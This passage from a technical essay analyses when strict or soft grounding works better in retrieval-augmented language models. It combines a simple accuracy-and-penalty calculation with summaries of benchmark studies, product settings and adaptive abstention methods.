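Whether strict or soft grounding scores higher depends mainly on how often the retrieved text is sufficient, how much the model knows when the text is insufficient, and how much harm a wrong answer does. A short calculation shows how these factors combine and when strict grounding scores lower than using no retrieval at all.

### A calculation with four quantities

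- s is the share of questions for which the retrieved text is sufficient.
- r is the model's accuracy on those questions when it has the text.
- k is its accuracy on all the questions with no documents.
- m is its accuracy from memory on the questions for which the text is insufficient.

A strict model answers only when the retrieved text suffices. If the text suffices for a share s of questions and the model answers a fraction r of those correctly, its accuracy over all questions is s × r. A soft model also answers the remaining questions from memory and gets a fraction m of them right, so its accuracy is s × r + (1 − s) × m. Strict grounding is therefore less accurate than no retrieval when s × r is less than k, the model's accuracy without retrieval.

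Suppose s = 0.6, r = 0.9, k = 0.6 and m = 0.5. The last three columns give the score for different values of λ, the wrong-answer penalty.

| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Declined | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Soft | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| No retrieval | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

At λ = 0, the strict model scores below the model with no documents, even though the documents help it on the questions they cover. Out of 100 questions, 60 come with sufficient text. The model would have answered 40 of those correctly from memory, and with the text it answers 54 correctly, a gain of 14. It declines the other 40, including 20 it would have answered correctly from memory, for a net loss of six correct answers.

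Both policies give the same answers when the text suffices, so only the other 40 questions separate them. The soft model gets 20 of these right and 20 wrong, which cancel out when λ = 1. In general, a soft model that always answers beats a strict one when m is greater than λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as for answering a single question. This condition doesn't depend on s or r, so a better retriever narrows the gap between the policies but changes which one is ahead only if it changes m.

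Developers can measure k easily, but m is probably lower. When few documents mention a fact, the retriever has fewer chances to find it and the model had fewer chances to learn it. If so, using k in place of m would make soft grounding look better than it is. In the example, soft grounding would appear to win up to a λ of 1.5 instead of 1.

Insufficient text can also raise m above k by supplying part of an answer. In Joren and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o on HotpotQA, k was 0.48 and m was about 0.60. With s at about 0.44 and r at 0.72, the calculation gives an accuracy of 0.32 for strict grounding and 0.65 for soft grounding. The strict figure is a prediction, because they didn't tell the model to decline.

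The condition s × r < k also implies that strict grounding beats no retrieval only if the retriever finds sufficient text for more than k/r of the questions. The next table applies this condition to results from Fasolino and from Fischer and colleagues, with coverage as an estimate of s and precision on attempts as an estimate of r.

| System | k | r | Share needed (k/r) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
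| Fasolino: Llama 3.1 8B, three passages | 0.837 | 0.884 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Fischer and colleagues: Qwen3.8-27B, five abstracts | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Fischer and colleagues: Qwen3.8-27B, full system without web access | 0.387 | 0.917 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

Fasolino's retriever found what the model needed for most questions, but that wasn't enough for strict grounding to win because the model already knew so much. Strict grounding needed sufficient text for far fewer questions in Fischer and colleagues' full system, because the questions were hard to answer from memory and the system read the papers accurately.

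### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that a strict model declines exactly when the text is insufficient. The tests with near misses showed that real models sometimes answer when the text is insufficient and decline when it is sufficient. If the strict model in the example answered from memory on half of the questions with insufficient text, its accuracy would be 0.64, above the 0.60 for no retrieval. A model that follows a strict policy imperfectly can therefore hide how much accuracy the policy would lose if followed fully.

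It also assumes r is the same under both policies. *RAG-Stress* supports this for prompts that give the documents priority, but a prompt that stresses declining to answer can lower r by making the model refuse questions the documents answer. Finally, it assumes the documents are true, since false ones change the comparison in ways that depend on what the model remembers.

The least realistic assumption is that irrelevant passages do not affect a model's ability to answer from memory. Such passages made Qwen2.5-7B fail most of the questions it could usually answer without them. Developers should therefore measure m with the insufficient passages in the prompt. Otherwise, they may expect gains from soft grounding that do not occur.

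### The same condition for a single question

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, derive a similar condition for deciding whether to retrieve documents for a given question:

P_ret × P_gen > P_param

P_ret is the probability that the retriever returns the right passages, P_gen is the probability that the model answers correctly given those passages, and P_param is the probability that it answers correctly from memory. These are the single-question versions of s, r and k, which are averages over many questions.

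Chen and colleagues assume that a model can't answer correctly when it has the wrong passages. That fits a strict model, which should decline to answer, but not a soft one, which may still answer correctly from memory. If the wrong passages did no harm, a soft model would answer correctly with probability P_ret × P_gen + (1 − P_ret) × P_param. This is greater than P_param whenever P_gen is greater than P_param, however poor the retriever. Poor retrieval is therefore enough to make documents reduce accuracy overall under a strict policy, but under a soft policy this happens only if the passages also interfere with the model's use of its memory.

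The paper's experiments show how much the benefit of retrieval depends on the model's own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer, with no retrieved passages and with three.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B: none | Qwen2.5-7B: three | Qwen2.5-72B: none | Qwen2.5-72B: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 18.7 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 39.5 |
| Natural Questions | 17.4 | 34.3 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
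| TriviaQA | 43.2 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| SQuAD | 12.2 | 27.6 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 22.6 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 22.9 |
| Average | 22.8 | 35.8 | 31.9 | 38.8 |

Retrieval added 13.0 points on average for the smaller model and 7.0 for the larger one. The difference is clearest on TriviaQA, where the larger model already answered most questions correctly without retrieval and gained less than two points. Its loss on WebQuestions may be due to how it phrased its answers, because its token F1 on that dataset rose slightly. When Chen and colleagues sorted questions by the model's confidence in its closed-book answer, retrieval lowered accuracy on the questions with the highest confidence, as the inequality predicts when P_param is high.

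The prompt included an instruction to answer "based on the above context" but no option to decline, so it matches neither policy exactly. The results show when documents help, but not how either policy would have handled the questions where they didn't.

### Model size and subject

Larger models usually store more knowledge, which raises m and favors soft grounding. They may also interpret retrieved text better, which raises r and improves both policies relative to no retrieval. The balance can vary by subject.

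Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five models on ten sets of medical questions. They retrieved five documents at a time from one of four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and patients' questions with doctors' replies from the site HealthCareMagic. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice exam questions.

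| Model | No retrieval | Worst collection | Best collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3% | 86.9% |

The three small models lost accuracy with every collection. The large models mostly lost less, but Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic, contrary to the paper's statement that the large models stayed within one or two points of the baseline. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, that model's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.1% with textbooks but rose to 91.7% with Yahoo Answers. Textbooks seem unlikely to be a worse source than Yahoo Answers, so something other than the quality of the information may have affected some of these scores.

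The prompt was a soft instruction to use the passages "to help answer the question". It didn't forbid the models from using their own knowledge or invite them to decline to answer, so a strict instruction can't explain the losses. The passages must have led the models away from answers they would otherwise have given.

Retrieval helped more when the document collection matched the questions. On 80 questions written from PubMed literature, PubMed abstracts raised Llama 3.1 8B's word-overlap score (ROUGE-L) from 21.7 to 27.4. On the other six sets of open-ended questions, most of them from the general public, changes were typically below one point and often negative.

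Nourbakhsh and colleagues also estimated r directly. They chose 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a judge model found that the retrieved text contained enough information, then added 20 unrelated documents to that text. These are the results with a keyword retriever.

| Model | No documents | Sufficient text | Sufficient text and 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
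| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Sufficient text helped the two Llama models a lot but didn't help the two Qwen models. With only 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so Qwen's small drops may be due to chance. The largest model had the lowest score with sufficient text, so size clearly isn't decisive. With the unrelated documents added, every model scored below the 0.33 expected from random guessing among three answers. The 20 added documents are four times as many as the paper's main experiments retrieved, though the paper describes them as a small amount of distracting text.

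If r is no higher than a model's closed-book accuracy on the same questions, strict grounding can't be more accurate than answering without retrieval, even with a perfect retriever. Soft grounding may not help either, because the models in this test were free to use their memory and still did badly. The study didn't test a strict prompt, which might have turned some of the wrong answers into refusals. That would matter to a user for whom a wrong answer is worse than a refusal.

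### Training data against retrieval

Finished models of different sizes also differ in how they were trained, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* by training their own models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built the retrieval collections from the same source and measured how much five retrieved passages helped on nine benchmarks.

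Their main measure is loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. They fitted this formula to the reduction in loss from retrieval:

gain = C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + η × R/10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the collection. The other symbols are constants fitted to each benchmark. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. By this formula, a model with one-hundredth of the parameters but the same amount of training per parameter gains about 16 times as much from the same collection. Ten times as much training per parameter cuts the gain by about 45%. On seven of the nine benchmarks, retrieval helped small and lightly trained models most.

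Multiple-choice accuracy mostly showed the opposite, with larger and longer-trained models gaining more from retrieval. Retrieved text made the right answer much more probable in small models, but apparently didn't raise it as far above the wrong options as it did in larger models. The accuracy result matters more for choosing a policy because users see the chosen answer, not its probability. It is also consistent with the small models' losses in the biomedical study.

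Retrieval can partly replace training. For models trained on more than about five tokens per parameter, each token in the retrieval collection reduced loss as much as several extra training tokens did. Most of the benefit came from small collections. A collection with one token per model parameter, or 3 billion tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model, gave a median of 91% of the largest observed gain.

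In another test, the collection contained only text that the model had seen in training. For models of 728 million parameters or more, retrieval kept 72% to 92% of its benefit. A model can evidently train on a text without being able to recall it. Developers therefore can't assume that m is high just because the training data covered a subject.

Singh and colleagues tested neither a strict nor a soft prompt. They scored the probabilities of fixed answers, so the models couldn't decline to answer. The models were also tiny by current standards. If further training raises m, a ban on memory should do more harm, but r may rise as well, and the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

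### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

The same model can have a high m on one subject and a low m on a closely related one. In *Connectomics Informed by Large Language Models*, Thompson, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether nerve fibers connect pairs of brain regions. They used two atlases, or schemes for dividing the brain into named regions. One is common in brain imaging research. The other, published in 2016, has 180 regions on each side of the brain, more than half of them new at the time. Each test had 100 pairs, half of them connected, so guessing would score about 50%.

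| Atlas and prompt | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar atlas, best prompts | 89–91% | 80.5% |
| Unfamiliar atlas, step-by-step prompt | 72% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar atlas, minimal prompt | 73% | 70% |

Retrieval lowered accuracy on the familiar atlas. On the unfamiliar atlas, it raised accuracy by eight points, but only when the prompt made the model reason about each region before answering. With the minimal prompt, accuracy fell by three points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

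The system also used different kinds of documents and instructions for the two atlases. For the unfamiliar atlas, it retrieved descriptions of where each region lies, and the model had to combine them with its own knowledge of anatomy to work out whether the regions were connected. Only soft grounding allows this. A strictly grounded model would usually have had to decline to answer, because knowing where two regions lie isn't enough to tell whether fibers connect them.

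For the familiar atlas, the system retrieved excerpts from 20,160 neuroscience papers. The model was instructed to decide "based on the text you are shown" and to provide supporting quotations, and it could answer "don't know", so the prompt was strict in effect. Strict grounding has a weakness here because papers describe connections much more often than they report that two regions are not connected, so a model limited to the papers will rarely find support for a correct "no".

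The results agree with the calculation, in which strict grounding loses when k is high and soft grounding gains when the text fills a gap in what the model knows. But the tests changed the atlas, the documents and the instruction together, so they can't show how much familiarity alone mattered. Some of the apparent errors with documents may be correct answers, because Thompson and colleagues used a reference map of fiber connections as the answer key, and that map lacks at least one well-documented connection.

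### How much of the evidence the retriever finds

When a question needs several facts, a retriever can find relevant text without finding enough to support the answer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested this on 2,255 questions about 609 news articles, with two to four annotated facts per question. The top ten chunks included at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. If a question needs every annotated fact, s is 0.19, but a developer who checked only for relevant text would estimate it at 0.82.

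They then tested models on 50 of the questions, with a strict prompt to answer only from the context and to reply "NA" if it didn't contain the answer. In the last row, the models received every article that held a needed fact, plus 20 others.

| Text supplied | Questions with all facts present | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 chunks | 14% | 58% | 42% | 38% |
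| 10 chunks | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| 50 chunks | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| 200 chunks | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| Full articles | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

Accuracy generally rose as the retriever supplied more of the facts. It was also far higher than a perfectly strict model could reach if every annotated fact were necessary. With ten chunks, such a model could answer at most 28% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 answered 60%. Some of the annotated facts may not have been needed, or the models may have guessed or used their memory despite the instruction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that s × r can greatly underestimate the accuracy of a real system with a strict prompt.

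Retrieving more chunks raises s, but it can lower r by adding distractions. These three models mostly performed well with 200 chunks. In the biomedical study, Llama 3.1 8B did best with five documents, and Mistral-7B's accuracy declined steadily after three. The best number of chunks for a strict system therefore depends on the model.

A second experiment shows how models that miss evidence end up refusing to answer. Banerjee and colleagues asked models questions about a research paper, giving them either 11 whole papers or three paragraphs retrieved from those papers. The questions identified the right paper only by an author's name or a few words of its title. The table shows the share of 38 answerable questions that each model declined to answer under the strict prompt.

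| Model | Whole papers | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 39.5% |

Most models refused about twice as often with retrieved paragraphs as with whole papers. The difference was similar in a larger test with 150 answerable questions, where three open-weight models refused 7–12% of the time with whole papers and 21–33% with retrieved paragraphs. The extra refusals helped on unanswerable questions, where "Unanswerable" was the right reply, so the two methods looked almost equal in the overall average.

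Both experiments compare retrieval with longer texts, and neither includes a soft prompt or a closed-book condition. They show that a strict system can miss many answers when retrieval is poor, but not that a soft system would recover them. A soft system might recover answers about widely reported news, but a model is much less likely to remember the details of one research paper. For questions about such details, a better retriever would probably help more than letting the model use its memory.

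### How readily the model guesses

The condition m > λ/(1 + λ) assumes that a soft model answers every question. Soft grounding does less harm if the model declines some of the questions it can't answer. Suppose that, of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers a share g wrongly and declines the rest. On the questions with insufficient text, it then scores m − λ × g × (1 − m) on average, while a strict model scores zero. Soft grounding therefore wins when λ is below m/(g × (1 − m)).

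The firm Artificial Analysis measures g for current models answering without documents. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm reports much lower rates for Google's models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last two columns of the table apply the formula to two illustrative values of m.

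| Model | Guessing rate (g) | Soft wins below this λ if m = 0.5 | Soft wins below this λ if m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always answers | 100% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 25 | 6.3 |

If a user thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, then by the formula, strict grounding is better with GPT-6.2 Astra and soft grounding is better with Gemini 4 Argon, at both values of m. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the subject or the retriever.

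The table uses the same m for every model, which is unlikely to be accurate. A model that rarely guesses may also withhold correct answers it is unsure of, which would lower its m. The guessing rates also come from different effort settings and from questions without documents. Retrieved text can make some models less likely to decline, so a developer would need to measure g again with passages in the prompt that are insufficient to answer the question.

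### Conditions and favored policies

In the table below, "measured" means researchers ran both policies on the same questions, and "inferred" means the result follows from the calculation or from studies that didn't compare the policies.

| Condition | Favored policy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The text is often insufficient, the model knows the subject and errors carry no penalty | Soft | Measured by Elchafei and colleagues |
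| The text contains the right answer | Almost no difference | Measured in *RAG-Stress* |
| The text is false and the model knows the truth | Soft, especially if the prompt puts memory first | Partly measured: *RAG-Stress* compared the policies on false text, but not with a memory-first prompt |
| A question needs several facts and the retriever finds only some | Soft, if the model knows the missing facts | Measured on HotpotQA, inferred for other questions |
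| The subject is private or very recent, so m is close to zero | Strict, if wrong answers do any harm | Inferred |
| Wrong answers are costly and the model often guesses | Strict | Inferred |
| The model rarely guesses and knows part of the subject | Soft, unless the penalty is very high | Inferred |
| Irrelevant passages badly disrupt the model's memory | Strict, unless wrong answers do little harm | Inferred |

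## Can a system choose the policy question by question?

Whether strict or soft grounding works better can vary by question, because the documents don't always contain the answer and the model's knowledge can be much stronger in some subjects than in others. A system that detected these differences could pick the better policy for each question. Commercial products usually use a fixed setting, but researchers are testing methods that choose case by case.

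### Fixed settings in products

Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a service that connects OpenAI's models to a company's documents, has a setting called "Limit responses to your data", which is on by default. According to Microsoft, the model tries to rely only on the documents when the setting is on, and adds its own knowledge when it is off. A separate setting named "strictness" controls how closely a document must match the question before the system passes it to the model. A high value can cause refusals, because it may filter out the document with the answer.

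Microsoft is retiring this service and recommends Foundry IQ instead. Its guide to connecting Foundry IQ to an agent sets the policy through written instructions. The suggested template tells the agent to use the company's knowledge base and to reply "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. A longer example adds that the agent must "never answer from your own knowledge under any circumstances". How strictly the agent keeps to the knowledge base therefore depends on how well the model follows the prompt.

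Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a switch called "Use general knowledge" on one Microsoft page and "Allow ungrounded responses" on another. When it is on, the agent draws on both its sources and the model's knowledge. According to a Microsoft support article, the agent falls back on the model when the sources lack an answer.

When the switch is off and the agent has used no source or tool in a turn, it blocks its reply and gives a fallback message instead. The developer Keima (2026), in *[Copilot Studio] Tried Generating Insights from Aggregated Numbers*, tested this on an agent with no sources, tools or web search. When asked for the tallest mountain in Japan with the switch off, the agent apologized that it didn't understand the question. With the switch on, it answered Mount Fuji.

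This rule tests whether the agent looked something up, not whether the source supports the answer. An agent that consults a source and then adds a fact from memory could still pass. The rule can also block a grounded answer. As Keima points out, figures that a user types into the chat count as conversation, so the agent can't comment on them with the switch off. Microsoft's documentation, which Keima quotes, warns that the agent may still use general knowledge when the switch is off. A Microsoft support article describes a customer whose agent kept mixing learned knowledge with the one source it was supposed to use.

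The equivalent setting for agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot is "discourage_model_knowledge". Microsoft states that an agent with this setting on doesn't use model knowledge, although the name suggests something weaker. The setting is off by default, so Microsoft's default is soft in Copilot but strict in the other product.

Google's NotebookLM, renamed Gemini Notebook in 2026 (*NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), answers questions about documents that a user uploads. A strict system should decline to answer when its sources lack the information, and Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a help page written under the old name, lists "Information not in sources" among the reasons the tool may fail to answer.

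### Early adaptive methods

Later work builds on ideas from two methods, Self-RAG and Astute RAG. Self-RAG trains a model to write special tokens as it answers, which mark whether it needs to retrieve documents, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports what the model has written. Astute RAG needs no training. It has the model generate relevant information from its own knowledge, compares this with the retrieved passages, groups the statements that agree and answers from the group that seems most reliable. Unlike Self-RAG, which mostly evaluates the documents, it also tries to evaluate the model's own knowledge.

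### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would throw away many correct answers, since the leading models in Joren and colleagues' tests got 35–62% of such questions right. Relying only on the model's confidence has a different weakness, because a text that merely looks relevant may raise it. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the two signals:

1. A rater model labels the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient.
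2. The system obtains a measure of the answering model's confidence in its answer.
3. A small separate model uses both to decide whether to give the answer or abstain.

The operator can make the system more or less cautious. A medical tool might answer only the safest half of its questions, while a trivia game might answer nearly all of them. The method raised the share of attempted answers that were correct by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The sufficiency label helped in most cases, whether the system answered many questions or few.

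A gain in precision at fixed coverage is worth more than the gains from the cautious prompts described earlier, which also lost answers. If a system attempts 70% of questions and its precision rises from 70% to 75%, correct answers rise from 49% to 52.5% of all questions and wrong ones fall from 21% to 17.5%. The system therefore scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

The sufficiency label is imperfect, however. To save computation, Joren and colleagues used a smaller rater called FLAMe for this method. It matched human labels in 87.8% of their test cases, compared with 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. FLAMe accepts only short inputs, so they split each text into chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole text sufficient if any chunk was. If a question needs two facts that fall in different chunks, the text will probably be labeled insufficient even though it contains both.

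Joren and colleagues also used sufficiency information to train the model to make the decision itself, but this didn't easily reduce wrong answers. After such training, a Mistral model abstained more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

The method decides only whether the model should answer, so the model can still mix retrieved text with its own knowledge when it answers. It also has no direct protection against false documents, because a false document can still be sufficient to answer the question.

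### Checking documents against a closed-book answer

Setiawan tested that weakness on the three small models described earlier. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", one passage correctly named Tami Lynn. Setiawan replaced her name with "Anne Archer" and put the altered passage among four that lacked the answer. The model should abstain because nothing in its prompt supports the correct answer.

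Three of the five policies used only a prompt. The other two also asked the question without documents and compared the results:

1. The model answers from the passages, with an instruction to abstain if they are insufficient. If it abstains, the process ends.
2. The model answers again from memory and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. If it abstains or gives a rating below 50, the system keeps the answer from the passages.
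3. Otherwise, the system looks for a conflict. In the answer check, it abstains unless the two answers have a token F1 of at least 0.8. In the passage check, a separate language model tests whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, and the system abstains if one does.

The table shows averages over the three models and two datasets. The last column covers questions that the model had answered correctly from good passages under the abstention rule.

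| Policy | Answered with misleading text | Answered with good text | Correct answers withheld with good text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention rule | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Answer check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Passage check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The models almost never answered when the passages lacked the answer, but with the abstention rule they still answered 41.6% of the questions with misleading text. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted name, and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first helped little. Under the instruction, the models check whether the passages contain enough information to answer, and an altered passage still contains enough.

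The answer check made the models much safer, but mainly by making them answer fewer questions, whether the text was good or misleading. Of the answers the models gave under the abstention rule, the answer check kept about 32% when the text was misleading and 42% when it was good, which is only slightly better than withholding answers at random. The passage check did better, keeping 34% when the text was misleading and 69% when it was good.

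Some of that advantage depends on unusually clean text. In the good condition, all five passages came from the set that supports the answer, with repeats when the set had fewer than five. When Setiawan replaced two of them with passages that lacked the answer, the passage check kept only about 52% of the answers. The check abstains if any passage appears to contain a contradiction, so extra passages raise the chance of a false alarm. These comparisons are approximate because the misleading test used only 532 of the 1,000 questions, and those were easier than the rest.

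The checks also relied on the models' own knowledge, which was poor. Without documents, the models correctly answered only 12.0% of the questions in the misleading test. The answer check blocked answers to about 24% of these questions, so in at least half of the blocked cases the closed-book answer must also have been wrong. In those cases, the check caught the false passage only because the two wrong answers differed. A wrong closed-book answer can also lead the check to reject a true passage, which would explain why it withheld half of the correct answers.

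When a model has no confident memory, the checks make almost no difference. Phi-4-mini declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions when given no documents. When given misleading text on that dataset, it answered 13.6% of the time with the abstention rule alone and 13.0% with either check. Neither check can catch a wrong answer that appears in both the model's memory and the altered passage. Setiawan therefore presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as methods for a working product.

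### Reading the model's internal activations

A model's internal activations may contain information about the text that its reply doesn't show. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used these activations to choose between answering, refusing and reporting a conflict between documents. Their conflict category doesn't include disagreement between a document and the model's memory.

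They took 2,391 questions from three datasets and replaced names in the documents, so that the models couldn't give the expected answers from memory. Each question then appeared with three sets of five documents:

- The "answer" set has one document with the answer and four distractors.
- The "refuse" set has five distractors.
- The "conflict" set has the document with the answer, a copy with a different answer and three distractors.

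The researchers ran a model on each prompt and recorded its activations at the last token, before it wrote anything. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each layer's activations and kept the layer that worked best on separate validation questions, usually one near the middle of the model. The table compares this classifier, which they call a router, with the best of four prompts that asked the model to make the same choice. Guessing would score about 0.33.

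| Model | Accuracy, best prompt | Accuracy, router | Router answered when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 0.35 | 0.69 | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 0.82 | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.34 | 0.91 | 7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.90 | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.82 | 0.82 | 7% |

The router beat every prompt on 15 of the 16 models and tied with the best prompt on gpt-oss-20b. Huq and colleagues also found that changing the activations at the most informative layer altered the models' behavior, which suggests that the models use this information when they respond.

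The comparison favors the router because it learned from thousands of labelled examples built in the same way as the test, while the prompted models got none. The researchers also scored the prompted replies by searching for set phrases, and limited nearly every model to 64 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B scored at chance with all four prompts, although the smaller and older Qwen3-4B reached 0.80 with two of them. This gap seems at least as likely to come from reply format as from ability. Self-RAG's score of 0.34 calls for the same caution, because its training didn't teach it to report conflicts in the set phrases.

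The conflict cases may also be too easy. They always contain two nearly identical documents, and the other cases normally don't, so the router could identify them by the duplication without detecting the disagreement. Two simple classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.36 and 0.37, which rules out some shortcuts but probably not this one. Cases with two copies of the same document and no disagreement would test whether the router relies on duplication.

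The router doesn't solve the problem of a single false document, because when the text contains only one answer, the scheme's correct label is "answer" whether or not that answer is true. It also doesn't determine when to use memory, because the experiment was designed to make the models' memories useless. A developer could use it to identify questions for which the text is insufficient, but would need another way to decide whether memory can fill the gap. The router also requires access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models generally don't give.

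### Merging two answers, or training the model to choose

GuarantRAG, a method presented at ACL 2026, has the model write one answer from memory and another from the documents, then merges them. This should work well when each answer supplies something the other lacks, such as a background explanation from memory and a recent figure from the documents. If the two contradict, the merging step still has to favor one. Decoding methods such as CK-PLUG make a similar choice at each token.

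*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rely on its memory when the context is wrong. In one test with false context, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 32.5% to 89.6% on questions the model could already answer from memory.

This large improvement shows that the false text had hidden the model's knowledge without destroying it. But the test can't show whether the model chooses well, because it includes only questions that the model could answer from memory. A model that ignored every document would score close to 100%. A harder test would mix in questions for which the document is right and memory is wrong, without telling the model which is which. ParamMute had the opposite problem, because its training improved accuracy with true text but also made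 the model repeat more false text.

### Answering from both sources with labels

A system could use both sources instead of choosing one, and tell the user which claims the documents support. For the Sugar Bowl question, it might reply that the player was Billy Vessels. It could add that the name comes from general knowledge because the passages don't give it, so the user has a reason to check it.

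Some users want this. On the community forum of Guru, which sells software for managing company knowledge, a customer named Nairac asked for fallback answers, introduced by a set phrase, when the documentation is incomplete. Another user suggested a prompt that makes the model label its best guesses. In Copilot Studio, an operator can mark a trusted source as "official", and replies that use it then begin with a distinctive notice. But Microsoft notes that this feature doesn't yet work with generative orchestration, the mode that the general-knowledge setting requires, so an operator can't combine the two.

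A label can describe where the model got a claim or whether the documents support it. Citation tests by Khan and Bhuyan and by Wallat and colleagues showed that models do not reliably report where they got a claim. A model that has an answer from training and then finds a matching passage may well label the answer as coming from the documents. It may also detect a conflict between its training and the documents without reporting it to the user.

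The second meaning is more useful for most users, and a reader or a separate program can check it by comparing each claim with the passages, whatever the claim's origin. Automatic checks are still weak, though. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the unsupported responses. A labelling program with that error rate would mark many claims from memory as supported, and users might then trust those claims more than they would trust an unlabelled answer.

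If labels are accurate and readers act on them, they strengthen the case for soft grounding. If an unmarked wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, answering from memory is worthwhile only when memory is right more than 75% of the time. If a warning leads readers to check the answer, so that a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold falls to 50%. The warning might also make a right answer less valuable, because the reader has to spend time checking it. None of the experiments described so far measured whether readers notice such labels or act on them, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

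### Knowing when memory is reliable

All these methods need an estimate of whether the model's memory is right about each question. The average accuracy m isn't enough, because the aim is to use the correct memories and withhold the wrong ones.

Consider only questions for which the text is insufficient. Let A be the share of correct memory answers that the system gives to the user, and B the share of wrong ones. Its average score is

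m × A − λ × (1 − m) × B

A strict system scores zero on these questions, so the adaptive system beats it when

A/B > λ × (1 − m)/m

A system that picks answers at random has a ratio A/B of 1. The table shows the ratio needed to beat strict grounding.

| Accuracy from memory (m) | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 12 | 36 |

Where the required ratio is below 1, plain soft grounding already does better than strict grounding. As the model's memory gets worse or errors become more harmful, the system must detect its own mistakes much more reliably. A low B is not enough, because a model can achieve it by withholding nearly all its answers, including the correct ones.

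Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini give a rough idea of what a model can do unaided. On SimpleQA, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong when it could decline, and 21.8% right when told to guess. Assuming it attempted every question when told to guess, it gave about 73% of the correct answers it could produce and 27% of the wrong ones when it could decline, a ratio of about 2.8. The model was clearly better than chance at judging its memory, but on questions this hard (m = 0.218), it would need a ratio of about 3.6 to beat declining everything at λ = 1.

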